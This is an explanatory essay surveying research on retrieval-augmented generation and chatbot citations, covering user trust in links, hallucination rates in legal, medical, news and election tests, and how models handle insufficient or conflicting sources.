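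Defenders can add that the choice of sources is even harder to see when a model answers from memory. Its developer also decided which texts to train on, and an answer from memory reveals none of them. With citations, a reader can at least see which sources the system presents as its evidence. A reader of the rent-control answer could notice that all four links lead to landlords' associations, but couldn't tell from the links that a tenants' page came fifth.

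### Citations and trust

Citations help only if readers use them, and several experiments suggest that people find the mere presence of citations reassuring. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask ten questions of their own, which ChatGPT answered. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five, and they rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some of those who saw citations were given random links from other participants' questions.

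Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be due to chance. The citations raised trust without improving the answers, because the researchers found even the relevant links afterwards, by searching the web for pages that matched the finished text.

Ding and colleagues' finding that trust rose even when citations were random is less clear than their summary suggests. In their statistical model, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of only about 0.13. With roughly a thousand ratings in each group, and ten from each person, a gain that small could be due to chance.

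About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, where "checking" meant only hovering the mouse over the number to see the web address. They checked citations in just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but sceptical people may be more likely to check. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than they trusted answers without citations. However, finding an irrelevant link did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

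Li and Aral provide stronger evidence that bad references raise trust as much as good ones. In a randomised experiment, they showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants trusted the same information less when they believed that AI had produced it. Adding reference links raised both their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

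Defenders again argue that readers can check a cited error but not one from the model's memory. Some experiments support them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and the researchers had vetted the sources for quality, which nobody does for readers on the open web.

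How a system displays its evidence also seems to matter. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only the source document with others who also saw either its most relevant passages or an AI-written explanation. The explanation made people accept more answers, and people who saw it were worse at detecting errors. The passages made people more cautious, though they tended to be too cautious about complex answers. A passage beside the claim is much easier to check than a numbered link, which may partly explain why these results differ from Ding and colleagues'.

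Even careful checking catches only some errors. In the invented example, the system that abstains still gives 1,539 wrong answers. In 729 of these, the generator misread a correct document, and a reader who opens the page can find the mistake. In the other 810, the page itself is wrong, and the citation will seem to confirm the answer unless something on the page, such as an old date, reveals the error. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a method for making citations more accurate, warns of this false sense of trust. If readers opened one link in ten, they would catch about 73 of the 729 misreadings.

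One attentive reader may still be enough to get a fault fixed. If one customer complains about the 2019 returns policy and the shop takes the page down, every later customer benefits. The shop can do this because it controls its own documents. But when a chatbot searches the open web, its maker can block a faulty page, and only the publisher can correct it.

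## How far does retrieval reduce false statements?

The failure rates in the four-step example were invented. Since 2024 several groups have measured real systems, and their results range from large improvements to small losses. The cleanest way to measure retrieval's effect is to run the same model on the same questions with and without documents, then grade both sets of answers by the same rule. Tests of finished products often have no version without documents, so they can show how often a product is wrong but not how much retrieval changes its error rate.

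### Legal research tools

Law seems well suited to retrieval because publishers already hold large collections of cases and statutes, which lawyers have to cite anyway. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues tested that tool in spring 2024, along with Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

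The researchers registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned law that differs between places or has changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand as accurate, hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded) or incomplete, which included refusals. A grader who independently marked 48 of the answers agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

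| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, excludes incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI seem equally safe when those answers are counted, but Ask Practical Law AI does worse when they are excluded. Its collection of practice guides often had nothing on the question, so its low hallucination rate comes largely from not answering.

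All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 over the whole set of questions. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of the apparent benefit of those two products came from answering fewer questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which pushed it to answer, and the commercial tools differ from it in more than their use of retrieved documents.

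Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down. Westlaw's tool said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. It also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the safeguard removes the citation but leaves the false statement, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

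The tools could also give very good answers. One question contained the false premise that a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by dismissed whistleblowers. Lexis+ AI corrected it and cited the section that Congress had since amended.

These figures describe the products of early 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool soon after the test.

### The same models with and without search

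Fan and colleagues reused many of the same legal questions in HalluHard, their harder test for systems that can search. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model generates the user's follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

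An automated checker then splits the answers into single claims, looks for each cited source on the web and reads it in full where it can. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, if the model has given its details wrongly, or if the source doesn't support the claim. The rate is

$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims that the checker could extract and verify}}\times 100\%$$

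In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper and writes that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination even though the reference is correct.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the rate for programming is the share of answers that contain an invented package, import or function. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the other fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

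They ran two models both with and without web search:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
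| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The gains were largest for research papers and medical guidelines, where a correct answer depends on the details of particular documents. In law, search made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking, perhaps because the doctrines behind bar exam questions appear many times in training data.

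Two of the rates rose with search, but by so little that it could be chance. Changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering had a bigger effect on its legal rate, which ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% without search. The table therefore shows that search can fail to help, but it isn't good evidence that search did harm.

Fan and colleagues measured whether the cited source supports the claim, so a 60% rate does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. A true statement with a misremembered title counts against the model, while an answer of "14 days" to the kettle question would pass if it correctly cited the shop's obsolete policy. A model without search is at a severe disadvantage because it has to produce its references from memory, so some of the improvement must come from better citations for things the model already knew.

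The researchers also counted the two kinds of failure separately for the questions about research papers, and one claim could fail in both ways:

| Model | Faulty reference | Claim not supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

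Search nearly eliminated faulty references, but models still often attributed claims to real papers that did not contain them. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-like pages, which it could presumably read. The researchers think this probably explains the gap between the two models.

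Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and the rate tended to rise with each turn in the fields that required citations.

The checker is imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people also labelled, it agreed with them 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The models are from late 2025, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate was already 13 points lower than GPT-5's, so current models would probably do better on the same questions.

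### Medical answers graded by doctors

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard RAG system made medical answers slightly worse, in contrast to the large benefit from search suggested by HalluHard's medical results. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 100 questions that patients had put to doctors online and 100 written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the results.

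The corpus combined respectable sources: PubMed (a large database of biomedical articles), clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, StatPearls (a reference work for doctors) and Wikipedia. The system searched it once with a retriever built for medicine and gave the model the top 16 passages.

The experts judged only 22% of those passages relevant. They worked from lists of facts that a good answer must contain, and counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the necessary facts. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever found texts about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

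Retrieval did not produce the expected improvement for either model. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. With 200 questions, GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers, which could be partly chance, and the doctors agreed only moderately with one another about which statements were true. But accuracy also fell on a larger set of the exam questions, which was marked automatically, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

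Kim and colleagues could also see where the loss came from, because they knew which necessary facts the passages supported. This is how many of those facts the answers included:

| What happened to the supporting passage | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever found it, model cited it | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
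| Retriever found it, model didn't cite it | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Retriever didn't find one | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the retriever found the right passage and the model used it. When the retriever found nothing useful, both models left out facts that they had included when answering without retrieval. The irrelevant text seems to have displaced those facts.

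Retrieval did not stop Llama from inventing references either. About 38% of its citations were to references outside the 16 passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those anywhere. GPT-4o cited outside the passages much less often, and the researchers could trace most of its extra references.

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. First, they trained a small model on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages before they reached the generator. Second, they had the generator write a draft answer and used the draft as the search query. A draft contains medical terms that the patient's question lacks, and searching with it raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

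They measured the repairs on five multiple-choice tests. With 32 passages, Llama's scores were:

| Test | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Kim and colleagues report their biggest gain on MedMCQA, 12 points over no retrieval. Standard retrieval accounted for 9.2 of those points and the repairs for 2.8. The repairs mattered much more on MedQA, where they turned a loss into a clear gain. GPT-4o improved by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but not on the other three tests, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. These are all exam scores, which can't show whether the repairs would also have removed false statements from the answers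 to patients.

Several differences help explain why search did so well on medical questions in HalluHard. Fan and colleagues built their questions from published guidelines, so a suitable document existed for each one. They tested newer models that could search the whole web. They also gave credit for a supported citation, while Kim and colleagues had doctors judge whether the statement was true. Without search, a model that gives the right treatment but can't name the guideline does badly in HalluHard but well in the doctors' test, so retrieval has less to add there.

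### News and elections

Ordinary users ask chatbots about subjects for which no expert has prepared a corpus. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes a test of how four chatbots handle the news. The chatbots gave 12,542 answers to 3,136 questions on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. AI judges graded the answers, after the company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

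About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rates were 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's error rate. But the judges' mistakes probably can't explain the gap between the best and worst chatbots.

Claude also had the best average score for source quality, but good sources evidently did not prevent errors. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier; NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Other errors were about numbers. For example, Gemini said that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

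The test's best-known result is that 90% of the answers about elections were flawed, but this figure includes partisan slant and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers were therefore flawed but contained no factual error.

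A test with a different format gave a much more favourable result. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports on six chatbots that answered 2,100 questions about the same day's news. Many of them got over 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers. The models can't have been trained on that day's events, so this is strong evidence that search can supply recent facts. But a multiple-choice question tests only one point and includes the correct answer among the options, while a free answer may have to get a dozen dates, names and figures right.

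Questions about how to vote also have definite answers, which official websites publish. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics given in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

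Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

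The States United Democracy Center checked whether ChatGPT and Google's AI answers sent voters to their state's official election website, and they did so less than half the time. An answer that fails this test can still give the right deadline, but it leaves the voter without the best place to confirm it.

None of these tests compared the same chatbot with and without search. They can't show whether Claude's errors came from bad pages, from misreading good ones, or from answering without looking anything up.

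### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to line up these percentages and conclude that chatbots are more reliable on voting than legal tools are on law. But the researchers counted different things:

| Test | Unit | What counts as an error | Version without retrieval | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer | A false statement, or a citation that doesn't support the claim | GPT-4 only | 17–33% |
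| Fan and colleagues | Mostly single claims | Cited source is faulty or doesn't support the claim | Same model | 30–38% on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer | At least one statement that a doctor judged false | Same model | 38% for GPT-4o, 61.5% for Llama |
| Forum AI | Answer | At least one verifiable factual error, according to AI judges | None | 9–43% |
| Voting test (Bot Mutiny) | Answer | Outdated or inaccurate information | None | 13.9% |

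The unit alone can change a rate several times over. If each statement has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer with $n$ statements contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 statements has about a 33% chance.

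In Kim and colleagues' study, the models wrote about 20 checkable statements per answer. With retrieval, more than 95% of the statements for which GPT-4o cited a source were correct, but 38% of its answers contained at least one error. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure while a critic quoted the second about the same answers.

Length also affects comparisons within a single test. In the legal study, Westlaw's tool wrote 350 words on average when it answered, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Its longer answers may explain part of its higher hallucination rate. A shorter answer isn't necessarily better for the lawyer, though, since it may leave out the point that decides the case.

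The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. Fan and colleagues looked for subjects on which models tend to fail, whereas the voting test used questions that voters actually ask. Error rates also don't measure harm. A share price that is off by a few dollars and a wrong voter registration deadline each count as one error, but only the wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

### When retrieval helps, does nothing or harms

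Comparisons within a study are more informative, and they make it possible to work out roughly when retrieval pays. Let $s$ be the share of needed facts for which the system finds a supporting passage and the model uses it. Let $g$ be the average gain on those facts and $l$ the average loss on the rest. The net effect is

$$s\,g-(1-s)\,l$$

which is positive only if $s$ is greater than $l/(g+l)$. In the medical study, Llama gained 6.4 points when it cited a supporting passage and lost 6.5 when there was none, so the system would need to find and use passages for about half the facts to break even. GPT-4o gained 3.5 and lost 2.1, which puts its threshold at about 38%. The retriever found support for only 33%, and the models left some of that unused. This is a rough estimate, because it treats facts with an unused passage like those with no passage at all, but it shows how a system can help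 on some questions and still do harm overall.

Retrieval helps most when the model's memory contains little useful information and a suitable document is easy to find. Examples are same-day news, a particular medical guideline and the details of a research paper. A bad passage can displace little correct memory in these cases, so $l$ is small and almost any successful retrieval is a gain.

Retrieval does little when the model can already answer correctly without it. GPT-4o's results on the easier medical exams did not improve even with both repairs, and search barely changed GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of false statements on legal questions. As models improve, this should become more common for well-known subjects.

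Retrieval does harm when a capable model receives irrelevant passages and gives them too much weight. Kim and colleagues saw this in a design that many medical systems use, with a corpus full of reputable literature. The poison ivy answer was wrong even though no false document was involved, so vetting the corpus would not have prevented the error.

They recommend trying a system with and without retrieval on a small set of questions before deciding to use it. They suggest that, in the longer run, a system could search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient, much like the systems tested on PopQA.

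## Do answers follow their sources?

The poison ivy answer in the medical study was wrong because the model closely followed passages that it should have set aside. On other questions in that study, the models left supporting passages unused. Researchers have studied what happens when the passages don't contain the answer, when they contradict the model's memory, and when they contradict one another. Others have checked the citations in finished products.

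### When the passages don't contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject without containing enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the context (the retrieved text) sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example from the same project. The question is which famous laboratory housed room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true. A passage explaining that a mistyped address may cause a 404 error is highly relevant but insufficient.

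By this definition, the shop's 2019 returns policy is sufficient for the answer "14 days", even though that answer is wrong. Without dates, the two policies together are insufficient because nothing in them shows which period applies. Adding dates to both makes them sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge whether contexts were sufficient. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort the questions in three larger tests by whether their context was sufficient. It was for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the supporting pages by hand, but for only 44.6% in Musique, where each answer depends on several linked facts.

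Retrieval made models decline to answer less often. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is intended, since a model should answer when its documents contain the answer.

Models can give more wrong answers when the retrieved context is insufficient. Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, which may be harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

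On the 115 examples that people had labelled, the models did as follows:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
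| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Each half of the table covers only 50 to 65 questions, so small differences mean little. But three of the four models answered at least one question in eight incorrectly even when the context was sufficient, and better retrieval alone would not remove those errors.

A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because the leading models still got 35–62% of such questions right on the larger tests. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and in others the model filled a gap in the context from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency rating and the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when the system should decline. With this method, the share of the system's answers that were correct rose by 2–10%.

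Training a model to abstain was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, including 400 with insufficient context whose answers they had changed to "I don't know". After training, the model declined to answer 2.2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8%.

Another option is to keep searching. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that does this. If a user asks for the specifications of a project's server, a single search may find only the server's ID number, which an agent can then look up in another database. Retrieving more text at once is riskier. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that longer contexts bring in more irrelevant material, which makes the answers worse.

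### When the passages contradict the model's memory

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested what happens when a document gives a different answer from the one the model would have given unaided. They put 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places to six models, first without a document and then with one. In many of the documents they had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. These are the results for cases in which only the memory or only the document was right:

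| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: adopted the document's error | Document right: adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

In the remaining cases the models gave some other answer, or stuck to a wrong memory.

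All six models accepted most corrections, so giving a model documents can update its answers, but they also accepted many errors. GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted correct documents about equally often, but GPT-4o adopted wrong ones nearly twice as often as Claude Opus, which suggests that a model can reject more wrong documents without also rejecting more correct ones.

One of two things that helped predict whether a model would use the document's answer or its own was how far apart the two answers were. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference source. Its answer from memory was 20 mg. It kept that answer when the document's figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to the document's figure when it was 30 mg, the correct dose, or 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum.

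The other factor was the model's confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability it assigned to its first answer. The lower that probability was, the more often the model followed the document.

The shop's obsolete policy is dangerous by both measures, because fourteen days is an ordinary returns period and the model has no knowledge of a small shop's rules that would contradict it.

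Wu and colleagues gave the models one document at a time in most of the experiment. When they added four more documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted fewer errors but were also less accurate overall, and more of their answers matched neither the model's memory nor the altered document.

These models are now old, and their exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. A later paper, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), varied how credible, detailed and recent the evidence was, for instance by attributing it to an anonymous online post. Evidence that supported the correct answer raised the models' confidence in every test. Conflicting evidence tended to leave them with low confidence, which the paper takes as a sign that the models were not simply following the evidence.

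What a model learned in training still affects its answers in 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once those articles enter the training data. This fits ClashEval, where models were somewhat less likely to follow a wrong document when they were confident in what they had learned. That protection is therefore weakest for recent and obscure facts, where people most need retrieval.

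### When the passages contradict one another

Readers also find it harder when passages conflict. Someone who searches for "is aspartame linked to cancer" will find respectable pages on both sides, and may look at who published each one, what evidence it cites and how carefully it is written.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models use such signs. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, then collected real web pages that supported each answer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side it took. The win rate of a passage $p$ is

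$$\text{win rate}(p)=\frac{\text{comparisons in which the model gives the answer of }p}{\text{all comparisons of }p\text{ with opposing passages}}$$

Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was presented in both orders because the order can affect the answer. A passage with exactly five pairings would therefore appear in ten comparisons, and if the model's answer agreed with it in seven of them, its win rate would be 70%.

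The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect on the win rate, and sometimes lowered it. Opening a passage with a statement that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though the statement added no evidence. The models' answers depended heavily on relevance and little on features that people treat as signs of credibility.

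Part of this result comes from the study's design. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't tell a medical journal from a blog by its name. The models also had to answer yes or no from the passages alone, even though the best answer to many of the questions was that the evidence is mixed. Still, the models could see the passages' references and tone. A system that passes bare text to its generator also gives it similarly little information about the sources.

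Newer chatbots sometimes assess their sources. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Asked about an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. On average, the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. That rate doesn't measure how often they weighed credibility, because a chatbot could correct a story by repeating a published fact-check.

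Poor sources still seemed to do harm. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to correct a false story than in answers that corrected it. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to point out disputed claims, conflicting sources, and sources with a particular viewpoint. OpenAI referred to its published rules for its models, which call for evidence-based information from reliable sources.

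A model may also contain information about a conflict that its answer doesn't reflect. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models sets of five documents and told them to answer, refuse if the evidence was insufficient, or report a conflict. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory. The three situations were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and most models did hardly better. Many of the smaller ones always chose to answer.

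Huq and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The classifier identified the situation correctly in 69–91% of cases, depending on the model. OLMo 3.1, the largest model in the study, recognised 44% of the conflicts when prompted, while the classifier recognised 90% from the model's activations. A comparable classifier that used only the words of the questions and documents scored 36%, so obvious differences in wording can't explain the result.

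The test probably understates what the models can do when prompted. All but one were limited to replies of 64 tokens, or word pieces. gpt-oss-20b was allowed 1,024 and reached 82% with its best prompt. The study also left out the largest commercial models.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Audits of finished products usually check the citations, because outsiders can't see which passages the generator received. Two common measures are citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of statements needing support whose citations support them. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

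$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{supported statements}}{\text{statements that need support}}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose that the shop's assistant gives this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Citation | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return a faulty kettle within 30 days of delivery. | 2026 policy | Yes |
| An earlier policy allowed 14 days. | 2019 policy | Yes |
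| The shop pays the return postage. | 2026 policy | No, the policy doesn't mention postage |
| You should descale your kettle once a month. | none | No citation |

Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is about 67%. The last sentence counts against recall even though the care guide would have supported it.

Either measure can mislead on its own. If the assistant dropped the citation for postage but kept the sentence, precision would rise to 100%, but the customer would still get the same unsupported promise. Neither measures whether an answer is true, so both scores would stay the same if the first sentence read "You have 14 days" and cited the 2019 policy. HalluHard's rate for questions that require citations is roughly the opposite of recall.

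### Audits of news answers

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools identify the source of an excerpt. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, gave each excerpt to every tool, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original article among the first three results.

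The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more correct answers and also more incorrect ones. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had links that led to error pages.

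Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the tools. A tool may have had no way to find those publishers' articles, but it could have replied that it couldn't find the source. The test is therefore better evidence about guessing and false attribution than about how often chatbots get the news wrong.

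OpenAI replied that it helps 400 million weekly users find good content through summaries, quotations and clear links, and that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, neither company addressed the specific findings.

A larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used questions that audiences had asked. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The assistants answered 30 common questions in late May and early June, and journalists rated 2,709 of the responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

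They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. So at least 11% of the responses had a serious sourcing problem without a serious accuracy problem. The results differed sharply by assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
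| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical segment from Radio France, a respected broadcaster, as evidence and altered a quotation from it. The link it gave for the segment led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information.

The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

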